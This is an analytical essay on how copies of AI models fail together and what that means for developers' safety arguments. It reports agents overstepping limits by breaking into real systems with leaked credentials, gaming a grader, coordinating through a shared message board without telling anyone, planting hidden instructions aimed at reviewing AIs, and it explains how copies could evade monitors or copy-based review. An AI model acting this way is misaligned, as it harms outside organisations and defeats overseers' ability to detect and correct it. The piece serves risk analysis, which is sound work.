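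Anthropic had already addressed this danger in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. The report argues that copies inside the company can communicate mainly through text, such as code and internal messages, which automated systems or employees monitor. If a complicated plan or a harmful idea spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably notice. Even a failed first attempt to spread one might alert the company. Copies could use a secret code to avoid detection, but recent models often struggle to write complex codes that monitors can't read.

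In its response to this report, Redwood Research largely agrees with the assessment of Mythos Preview. It objects that later models will probably be better at planning in secret and might tamper with other copies without sending them messages. It also doesn't think a record with no serious attempts to spread misbehavior would be very reassuring, because misaligned copies might wait for a good opportunity before trying.

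The notebook case partly supports both sides. The refusals spread in plain text, so a person who read the notebook could see what had happened. But the automated scores had not triggered an alert, and by then three days had passed.

The damage possible during such a delay depends on how quickly the copies influence each other. If the number of new cases doubles every day, one affected copy leads to eight new cases on the third day. If it doubles every hour, a million copies could be affected in less than a day, before anyone opens the notebook. Anthropic therefore relies on this kind of monitoring mainly for attacks that take days and for damage it can undo.

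## Have copies acted together in real incidents?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a joint attack on Hugging Face, and roughly 95% of them were copies of a single OpenAI model. OpenAI's technical report calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. The agents divided up the work and followed one another's instructions, so they were coordinating rather than just failing at the same time.

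The agents were taking ExploitGym, the test of hacking skill mentioned earlier. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called a *flag*, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do.

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in Artifactory, a software library that all the agents could use. Others replied. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting, and by July 13 about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet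 and shared them. The next day it found a way to get private data out of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join it.

The share of agents that joined depends on which agents we count.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
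| Agents active during the attack that had been on the board for at least four hours before it | 533 | Over 90% |

OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched. The 3.5% figure is based on 20,000 agents, and with 70,000 it would be 1%. At most a third of the roughly 670 board users outside the group of 533 took part. METR found that agents arriving during the attack joined very quickly, so many of these users had probably stopped running before it began.

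The 3.5% figure averages over many agents that never saw the board, and the 90% figure covers only agents that had already spent hours there, so neither describes the model's behavior in general. The 700 attackers were all reading the same board during the same set of tests, so for estimating how often such attacks will happen, they are closer to a single observation than to 700 separate ones.

### How the copies found each other

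Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones that none of OpenAI's models had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, none of the company's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the specified weakness.

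Impossible tasks alone can't explain the attack. If 22% of 20,000 agents had one of the unsolved tasks, that would be 4,400 agents, far more than the 1,200 that used the board. The agents' reasoning budgets also mattered. OpenAI varied them, setting some far higher than its products allow, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the board. An agent with a small budget might use it up before exploring much beyond its task.

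The persistent agents converged on Artifactory. They could use it to install software, so it was an obvious place to look when a task seemed hopeless. It also didn't isolate its users from one another, so an agent looking through it could see traces of what others were doing.

The model's training had made this more likely. In May and June, agents in training had left notes for one another in the same library. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but agents began communicating through it again within a day of the tests restarting. This happened independently at least twice, since the agent that started the main board didn't know that others had been using a different one for about five hours.

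So copies that had not been in contact had the same idea, which suggests a shared disposition. OpenAI believes the model picked it up from exercises in which it was supposed to work with other agents, and that later training reinforced it. Erasing the messages on the board did not remove this disposition.

The copies also shared a mistaken belief. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out a shortcut to the flags. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the answer, and this belief spread through messages. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to learn about or fool the check, and much of the work on the board, including the attack on Hugging Face, was part of that effort.

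### What did the messages add?

Before the agent got into Hugging Face's servers, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack. Over the following hours, the share rose above 90%. Through the messages, agents learned of an opportunity that few would have found alone.

A message from one agent could also overcome another agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had asked it to attack them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and went ahead.

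It's less clear that the messages changed what the agents wanted, because most were pursuing a goal they already had. METR had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. METR found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were acting on a direct assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

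The agents on the board had usually found it while looking for a way to cheat, so they would probably have misbehaved more than average even without it. In May, for example, an agent in a training run used exposed Hugging Face credentials to search for a file it needed, apparently without prompting from other agents. Attacks by lone agents might also have been common in July, but it's impossible to tell from METR's transcripts how common they were, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board.

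We also can't tell from the board's total of 1,200 agents whether the growth condition from the previous section was met, because that total depends on how many agents OpenAI started as well as how readily each one drew in others. Growth slowed after the first three hours, with the number of agents posting rising from 53 to 76 by the sixth hour. Many more joined after OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11.

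However, some of what happened is hard to explain without the messages. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but give the others information, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent urged it to "please honor commit". The volunteer appears to have gone through with the experiment after reasoning that fairness required it.

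The agents also developed something like management. One agent with a very large budget sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent. Agents also asked each other to hold off, claimed ownership of shared tools, and vetoed plans. The system often broke down. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent.

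To measure the effect of the messages, a developer would have to repeat the tests with and without a shared board. Nobody has published such a comparison.

The attack slowed early on July 12, when many agents suddenly stopped running for reasons METR could not determine. All 11 of the agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then. But many ordinary participants had stopped too, and the agents had learned little of use about the grader, so the slowdown doesn't show that the attack depended on its coordinators.

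In later preliminary experiments by OpenAI, a model's tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym fell, in some cases by 100-fold or more, when it had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The agents in July had only lighter, more generic instructions. This was another condition they all shared, and it may have mattered as much as the board did.

### Refusing without raising the alarm

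OpenAI quotes one agent that saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another agent asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. The agent that had found the credentials and the way into the servers vetoed the idea as a form of manipulation.

Some copies refused to join, but METR's search of the transcripts found none that tried to tell a person what was going on, and only between three and six that considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had had a 1% chance of reporting it, we would expect about 12 reports. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to do it.

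One caveat to these counts is that the investigators had too much text to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize it. Sol was also the second model in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

Sol may have been less prone than the internal model to join the attack. Of the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main board, 122 were Sol's. If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol, about 35 of those 122 joined, or roughly 30%, compared with about 60% for the internal model. These estimates are rough, and the difference could come from when the agents ran or how long they had.

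On July 19, agents running on a different internal model, in a separate test, found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access there. They did not need to exchange messages with the earlier agents to do this.

### An account left for other runs

Another case from the same summer also involved a model leaving something for other agents. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Claude Mythos 5 targeted real software developers while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking ability. It also submitted code with hidden instructions meant to take over any AI assistant that reviewed it. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

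iTnews reports that in a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that other agents taking the same test could find and use the account. It later left them written instructions on how to coordinate.

This is good evidence that one copy tried to coordinate with others, though it falls far short of what happened at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents answered. The attempt also matters for interpreting tests, because researchers usually treat repeated runs as separate trials. That is wrong if an early run can leave an account or a set of instructions online that remains after the agent is restarted and that a later run will find.

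It is uncertain what the agent in the original incident believed. It wrote at one point that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. In August, AISI said its evidence on this was mixed.

### Seven break-ins at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, though it did not necessarily go online in all of them. In six of the runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations.

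Anthropic later found a batch of transcripts that this first search had missed, including a seventh run, from January, that had also ended in a break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Most of those runs offered no comparable opportunity, so seven in 481 million would be a misleading rate.

The runs that ended in break-ins had a lot in common. They all came from tests built by the same outside company. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this false. Its task was to break into a fictional target and bring back a flag, and it was not told which systems were off limits. There were only seven break-ins, far fewer than we would expect if a shared error were enough to make copies fail together.

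Many of the runs probably had internet access, but the error became dangerous only in particular circumstances. In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude had trouble reaching its intended target. In another run, Claude couldn't reach its target either, and scanned about 9,000 others before breaking into one. Where the exercise worked as intended, Claude would have had little reason to look elsewhere.

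The clustering of the break-ins fits this explanation. The four runs with the misleading name all came from one test, used Claude Opus 4.7, and attacked the same company. As an illustration, if 100 tests had each contributed the same number of runs and the six break-ins in the first search had fallen among them at random, the chance of four or more landing in the same test would be about 1 in 70,000. In all four runs the model eventually recognized that the company was real, but this never made it stop. Anthropic found no communication between the runs, so a shared trigger is the most likely cause of the cluster.

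### Rare overall, common in the wrong context

Anthropic's models could still misbehave often once they met the trigger, despite the low overall rate. In a simulated test with a broken task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems.

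If the six break-ins came from contexts that lead to a break-in 80% of the time, only about eight of the 141,006 runs would have contained such a context. At a rate of 30%, about 20 would have. This is only an illustration, because the break-ins involved several models. If someone had started 1,000 copies of Mythos 5 on that broken task with a live internet connection, several hundred might have attacked. The number at Anthropic may have stayed low because the trigger seldom came up, rather than because the copies that met it were reluctant to attack.

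In one case, an internal research model stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real. This was partly luck, because the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript. A single run can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, since sampling might also produce an attack that most copies would not have made.

The worst incident also shows how much a copy's judgment depends on what it has already written. Mythos 5 spent many hours publishing a malicious software package while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to have come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognized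 about 1% as signs of the real internet during the incident.

The weights were the same, so the difference came from the context. Copies that start with a fresh context can therefore catch an error that one copy has reached through its own reasoning. That advantage may disappear if they also read the first copy's reasoning. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitoring systems on this transcript, the monitor missed the attack because the model's explanations persuaded it that nothing real was at stake.

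A false belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, though. Anthropic reran the model from two early points in the transcript, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 more often said that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. So a second copy at the same point might well have attacked too, even without a message from the first.

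The share of agents involved in the attack at OpenAI was hundreds of times higher than the share of runs with break-ins in Anthropic's review. The message board can't account for all of that difference. OpenAI had trained its main model to persist and to work with other agents, many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents had very large budgets. The companies also counted different things. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were only those where access was possible, while OpenAI's total covers every agent it launched.

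Still, the comparison suggests that a shared fault produces a mass failure only if the trigger reaches many copies or something connects them. Both conditions held at OpenAI. The agents in Anthropic's seven runs had internet access, so they could have left messages for other copies, as the Mythos 5 agent did in the AISI test. Anthropic found no sign that any of them tried.

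## When do many similar failures add up to one large event?

If 500 copies of a model misbehave on the same day, a company may face 500 small repairs or one disaster. The outcome depends on how the failures combine as well as how many there are.

*Scattered* failures happen at different times and for unrelated reasons, as when one agent deletes the wrong folder in March and another fakes a test result in June. *Simultaneous* failures happen when a shared trigger sets off many copies at once, although none of them is trying to help the others. Waymo's taxis stopped at the same time during the power cut, for example, without any shared aim of blocking traffic. *Coordinated* failures happen when copies adjust their actions to one another's to reach a common goal, as OpenAI's agents did when they divided up the attack on Hugging Face.

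Simultaneous failures become a coordinated attack under four conditions. The copies must act at the same time, before anyone can repair the early damage, and they must act on the same target. Their actions must add to each other's effects rather than interfere. The copies also need a way to align their plans, either by exchanging messages or by each making a choice so obvious that it can expect the others to make it too.

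A shared trigger can make copies fail at the same time, and often against the same target, since copies that meet the same trigger tend to be working in the same place. Their actions may then add up by chance, so simultaneous failures can do as much damage as a coordinated attack even if no copy has a plan.

### Five hundred weakened checks

A hypothetical company has 5,000 security checks in its code, such as password prompts and permission tests. The checks guard 1,000 routes to something valuable, with five checks on each route, and an intruder can get through a route only if all five of its checks are weak. Suppose 500 coding agents, all copies of one model, each weaken a check that is getting in the way of their work.

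Suppose a company has 1,000 routes into its systems, each protected by five different checks. If copies of a model weaken 500 of these 5,000 checks at random, a tenth of them are weak. The chance that all five checks on a particular route are weak is about 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 routes is open is about 1%. The company will almost certainly have 500 checks to repair but no breach.

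| How the agents weaken the checks | Chance that at least one route is open |
|---|---|
| 500 different checks at random, all on one day | 1% |
| 500 at random over a year, each repaired within a week | Less than 1 in a million |
| 1,000 different checks at random, all on one day | 27% |
| 500 different checks on one day, all in a department that has 1,000 | Over 99% |
| The same check, 500 times | 0% |
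| The five checks on one route, by five agents working together | 100% |

Doubling the number of weak checks makes an open route 27 times as likely, because a route opens only when five failures coincide. Concentrating the agents in one place has an even larger effect. If all 500 work in one department, half of its checks are weak and about six of its 200 routes are open, although no agent intended this.

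Extreme similarity can protect the company, because if every agent weakens the same check, the other four on that route still work. But many real systems rely on a single login service, and if the agents all weaken it, they may open every route at once. Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about AI safety techniques. Developers increasingly use several so that one can catch what another misses, but this works only to the extent that the techniques don't fail together.

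Five agents working together can succeed where 500 working separately would probably fail, and they are harder to catch. If reviewers have an independent 1% chance of spotting each such change, they have a 99% chance of spotting at least one of 500 but only a 5% chance of spotting at least one of five. Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview relies partly on this difference. It argues that planting security holes that would greatly help a later AI would take either considerable strategic skill or many attempts, and that catching a fairly small share of the attempts would probably be enough.

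An open route also does no harm until somebody uses it. After uncoordinated failures, an intruder would have to find the route before the company repaired it, whereas agents working together would already know where it was.

When a person supplies the plan, copies' actions can add up to an attack even if each copy's task looks like ordinary work. Anderson describes how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave the tasks to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognize the attack in this divided form.

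### Agreement without messages

Two friends who lose each other in a museum may both go to the main entrance, each expecting the other to think of it. Game theorists call an obvious common choice like this a *focal point*. Copies of a model should be unusually good at finding focal points, because they will probably come up with the same options.

Anthropic's August study of groups of agents gives several examples of agents making the same choice without trying to match. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents could choose any subject, yet they repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since their contexts will differ and some will run on other companies' models.

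*Self-Coordinated Deception in Current AI Models*, a forum post by a newcomer to alignment research, tested what happens when copies try to give matching answers. Some researchers have proposed catching a dishonest model by questioning several isolated copies and comparing their answers. The method would fail if each copy could guess which lie the others would tell.

In the experiment, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o took the role of a student who had skipped homework to play video games and needed an excuse. One prompt asked only for a good excuse. The other added that several copies were answering the same question and told the model to use focal points to find the most common answer. Each model answered each prompt 100 times.

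With the plain prompt, o3's most common excuse was a family emergency, which appeared in 66% of answers. When it tried to match, 91% of its answers blamed illness, and nearly all of those mentioned a fever, flu or a stomach bug. At these rates, ten copies questioned separately would all claim a family emergency less than 2% of the time with the plain prompt, but would all blame illness about 39% of the time when trying to match.

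GPT-4o's most common type of excuse rose from 39% to 75%, but this result is less clear. With the plain prompt, its two most common types were family responsibilities and family emergencies, which overlap, so its answers may already have been more alike than the 39% suggests.

The experiment was small, with one question and no follow-ups. It measured whether the models could coordinate a lie when told to, not whether they would choose to. It can't show whether o3 was predicting other copies of itself or just picking a common excuse, as a person might. A questioner could make it harder for the copies to match their answers by asking each one something slightly different.

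Matching is also easier than dividing up work. In the codebase example, five agents have to weaken five different checks to open a route, but copies with identical contexts will tend to choose the same check. If each of the five picked a check at random, they would cover all five only about 4% of the time. With 25 copies picking at random, the chance rises to 98%, so a large enough group could open the route without exchanging messages, provided every copy targeted the same route.

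Current models may be bad at choosing at random. Anthropic tested whether models could take a harmless action at a specified low rate. In the more realistic versions of the test, which offered no obvious source of randomness and no method for producing it, every model's rate fell to about zero. But copies may not need to randomize if their contexts already differ. Agents assigned to different parts of the code will run into different checks, which divides up the work without anyone arranging it.

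Copies that think alike don't necessarily cooperate. Anthropic had agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does it. Although the agents could talk, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. In a pricing game, however, agents acting as rival sellers matched prices to the penny without any direct messages, since seeing a public list of prices was enough for them to coordinate.

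### Copies that get in each other's way

An agent's goal comes largely from its instructions, so copies of one model can have opposing goals. Anthropic asked three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran this test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or were never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent won by force before giving up its advantage.

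The truces are only partly reassuring, because the same ability to reach an agreement and stick to it would help copies that were misbehaving together. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers honored the result by abandoning their users' instructions.

Copies are less likely to clash when one copy's success also helps the others. Only one language could win in Anthropic's test, but in the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents could use the same information about the grader.

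Agents that get in one another's way can still cause a large failure for everyone else. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competed to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Together, the requests closely resembled a deliberate attack on the system.

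Newer models are better at combining their work. When Anthropic had 80 agents work on a single game, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups each proposed around 900 changes to the code, but few were merged into the shared version, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly by having each agent stick to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents worked on the same files.

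Coordination adds less when a job divides easily. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group produced about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the code that both the group and the separate agents searched, the amount of text per flaw was similar. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, because many agents can act before defenders respond, and one agent can use another's discovery to decide what to look for.

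### Does a large failure need a shared goal?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world that grows dependent on AI systems, some of which seek influence. At first, the influence-seeking systems gain the most by being useful and appearing harmless. Eventually, society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems then no longer benefit from behaving well.

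Christiano expects many AI systems to fail together during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He expects a few to fail first in response to the crisis, making it worse and pushing others into situations unlike those in their training, where they fail too. The systems can act at the same time without exchanging plans because they have similar incentives and the crisis gives them all an opportunity.

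One reader objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely, because the leaders have no reliable way to commit to such a plan. Another reader replied that strong commitments may not be necessary. During China's warlord era, for example, many military commanders seized power for themselves.

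Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems will probably be aligned or misaligned together. Training a system costs far more than running it, so most organizations will use copies of an existing one. Competitors will imitate whatever training method worked, and developers will use each generation of AI to help build the next. If the systems were deceptive, their similarity would make it easy for them to coordinate. They could also wait for the best moment to turn on people together, so there might be no smaller incident to serve as a warning.

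Critics responded that systems built the same way can still differ in alignment if developers adapt them to different tasks with different data. Even identical systems can conflict if each pursues its own gain, as the fight over programming languages later showed. The jailbreak study of twin models supports Hubinger's claim more strongly for close copies than for separately trained models.

Hubinger's argument also fits pervasive misalignment better than context-dependent misalignment, which leaves most copies behaving well at any given moment. In its April report, Anthropic argues that many small misaligned actions could in that case add up to a catastrophe only if the first misbehaving copy gains significant control over what later copies see, or if the same triggers are reliably present in many similar contexts. It also notes that a rare trigger may not coincide with the best opportunities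 to do harm, although the two could be related.

Anderson thinks developers underestimate the danger of context-dependent misalignment. He warns of "sudden turns" by large groups of agents that have no lasting hidden goal. Many of an AI company's agents work in one large codebase, and something in it could make all of them misaligned at about the same time. Anderson suggests that in the worst case they might try to seize control or sabotage the company's safety work. He accepts that such failures are less dangerous than a conspiracy of copies waiting for a signal, and finds Anthropic's overall assessment of present risks broadly reasonable.

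Anderson also argues that the groups that form may have more ambitious goals than a typical agent, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and so has more reason to recruit others. The Hugging Face attack gives mixed support for this, since the agents sought help when stuck but kept to the modest goal of passing their test.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because a shared codebase is one way to meet Anthropic's condition that triggers recur in many contexts. Thousands of agents may load the same instruction file every day. It is still uncertain whether any misbehavior the file triggered would have a single target. If a bad instruction made agents careless about security checks, the result would probably resemble the 500 random changes, with many repairs and a small chance of a breach. If the instruction specified which route to open, it would align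 the agents' plans, so they would no longer need to predict or message one another.

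## Which safety arguments by AI developers depend on independence?

Developers seldom state how similarly they expect copies of a model to fail, although a safety argument can depend on it. The clearest published case is Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, which openly relies on independence twice. Anthropic argues that a model that attacks at all will probably attack more than once, giving the company several chances to notice. It also suggests that copies that rarely misbehave can supervise one another.

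Anthropic separately estimated how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt an attack and how likely an attempt was to succeed, and it rated the overall risk as very low. An attack here means an action that could lead to serious harm later, such as planting a security hole for a future AI to use or tampering with a future model's training data.

### Would a model attack only once?

In much of Anthropic's monitoring, automated systems and employees review what agents have already done, so they may find an attack too late to prevent it. That can be acceptable if the damage is reversible, because catching one attack lets the company undo the damage and stop later attacks. The worst case is a model that attacks once, goes unnoticed and never tries again.

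Anthropic considers this unlikely because, for the most common risks, it expects a model's decisions on separate opportunities to be "roughly independent". Suppose there are n good opportunities and the model attacks on each with probability p. Then:

P(exactly one attack) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The single attack could fall on any of the n opportunities, and the model must not attack on the other n − 1. If p is very low, the model will probably never attack, and if p is high, it will probably attack several times. The chance of exactly one attack is greatest when p is 1/n, so that the model attacks once on average. That chance is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

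| Good opportunities | Highest possible chance of exactly one attack | Lowest possible chance of no attack or at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |

With more opportunities, the figures change little, approaching 36.8% and 63.2%. So even a model trying to attack exactly once would probably either never attack or attack more than once. Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to attack at the ideal rate, which makes exactly one attack even less likely.

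The footnote with this calculation misprints the chance of no attack or at least two as (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance of exactly one attack. The correct expression is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The footnote's percentages (about 63% for large n, and over 55% when n is 3) match the correct expression, so the misprint doesn't affect the argument.

A bigger problem is that the calculation shows that the model probably won't attack exactly once, but not that a model that has attacked once will probably attack again. With many opportunities and p at 1/n, the 63% consists of a 37% chance that the model never attacks and a 26% chance that it attacks at least twice. So if it attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it does so only once. If it averages 0.1 attacks instead of one, that chance rises to 95%. After a first attack, a second is more likely than not only if the average is above about 1.26.

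The developer's main concern is an attack that nobody notices, and the argument is stronger on this point than you would expect from the 63% figure. If monitoring has an independent 90% chance (an invented figure) of catching each attack, the chance that the model attacks at least once without ever being caught is about 4%, even at the attack rate that maximizes that chance.

### Correlation that helps the argument

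If a shared trigger causes the attacks, repeat attempts become more likely. Suppose the model still averages one attack, but there is a 5% chance that the company's code contains a trigger, in which case the model attacks about 20 times, and otherwise it never attacks. Then there is a 95% chance of no attack, but if the model attacks once, it will almost certainly attack again.

Uncertainty about p doesn't weaken the argument either, because the 37% limit applies whatever p is, provided the decisions are independent given p.

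Misbehavior can recur readily across runs of the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test. If runs go wrong independently at that rate, the chance of only one bad run in 43 is about 1 in 2,000. But the test repeated the same conditions in every run, while in ordinary work a dangerous combination of task and tools might occur only once.

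### Choosing one opportunity

The 37% limit also assumes that the model is equally likely to attack at each opportunity. A model that attacked only at its best opportunity would attack exactly once.

Anthropic tested for something like this ability with secret side tasks, in which a model has to do something extra without a monitor noticing. It told Mythos Preview to attempt only the tasks it was confident it could complete unnoticed. In one set of tests, the model attempted a single task and succeeded unnoticed about 35% of the time, significantly better than without the instruction. In another set, the same instruction lowered its success rate on the tasks it attempted. Anthropic concluded that the model can't reliably pick good opportunities, though it noted that the tests don't closely match the real risks.

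A narrow trigger could have the same effect without requiring any skill from the model. If one opportunity in a thousand contains the trigger, a model that always responds to it will attack on that one and behave well on the other 999.

The limit also fails if one attack makes the next less likely. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or prompts to discourage further attacks. But copies that can see one another's work might stop attacking even without such a change. For example, if a single security hole is enough, a copy that finds one already in place need not plant another.

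### When repeat attacks don't help

Repeated attacks give a developer more chances to detect misbehavior, but this helps only if there is time to respond between them. If 20 attacks each have a 90% chance of being caught and come about 18 days apart, somebody will notice after 1.1 attacks on average and can prevent most of the rest. If a software update sets off all 20 within an hour, somebody will almost certainly notice, but all 20 will already have happened. Anthropic recognizes part of this problem, because it relies on after-the-fact monitoring only for damage that it can undo.

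Attacks that share a cause may also share a reason for going unnoticed. The table compares two monitoring systems that each catch 90% of attacks on average. The first has an independent 90% chance of catching each attack. The second always catches nine out of ten kinds of attack and never catches the tenth, and the model keeps repeating whichever kind it starts with.

| Average number of attacks | Chance of an attack that nobody ever notices, if detection is independent | The same chance, if the monitor has a shared blind spot |
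|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 1 in 76 million | 10% |

A model that keeps attacking will soon be caught if each attack has an independent chance of being detected. But further attacks don't make discovery more likely if the same blind spot hides them all, and the developer may take the lack of alerts as evidence that the model is safe.

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that repeated incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic found three of them only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The incidents probably went unnoticed for a shared reason, since the tests were supposed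 to have no internet connection.

Zvi cites this delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice attacks on its own systems. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's argument concerns agents doing internal work, and its routine monitoring didn't cover most tests. But the case shows that four similar incidents can be no easier to find than one if monitoring doesn't cover them.

Zvi also doubts that a serious attack would stand out from the misbehavior that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If agents often work around restrictions to finish their tasks, staff could see every attempt and still dismiss each one as routine.

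Independence would be least plausible if someone had tampered with the training data. Anthropic points out that such data could include detailed instructions on which actions to take and how to coordinate them. Every copy would then start with the same plan, without needing to communicate. Anthropic considers such tampering very unlikely but says its monitoring would be somewhat less effective against it.

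### Can copies check other copies?

Anthropic gives several reasons for considering context-dependent misalignment less dangerous than misalignment that affects most of what a model does. One is that agents that misbehave only rarely can help supervise others, "provided we expect their alignment failures to be independent".

Suppose copies of a model complete a million tasks and misbehave in 1,000 of them. Another copy reviews each task and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to report misbehavior. If the two copies fail independently, only about one of the 1,000 cases goes unreported.

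Now suppose a single trigger causes all the misbehavior. It is present in 2,000 of the tasks, and any copy that meets it misbehaves half the time, so the workers still misbehave in 1,000 tasks. If the reviewer also has to read the file containing the trigger, it covers up half of those cases, so 500 get through instead of one. If the reviewer reads only a summary and meets the trigger a fifth of the time, about 100 get through. The share of misbehavior that gets past the reviewer is roughly the chance that the reviewer also meets the trigger, multiplied by h, the rate at which a copy misbehaves when it meets the trigger.

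This example assumes that whatever makes a worker misbehave also makes a reviewer dishonest, which may be too pessimistic. A test that no program can pass might lead a copy to cheat if it has to write the program, but not if it is checking the program for cheating.

Anthropic ran a few simulated scenarios in which one copy monitored another and might have been inclined to overlook the other's bad behavior. It found nothing concerning, but AI had written the scenarios, which were probably not very realistic, and Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, that Claude models had scored during training and testing, and saw no sign of deliberate tampering.

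A reviewer can also fail because of something only it sees. In the labeling experiment described earlier, one sentence about how the labels would be used made Claude Opus 4.8 an unreliable grader. A worker would never see that sentence, so the reviewer's failures could be unrelated to the worker's. But if a company had five copies review each task and put the sentence in all their prompts, the five could easily fail together.

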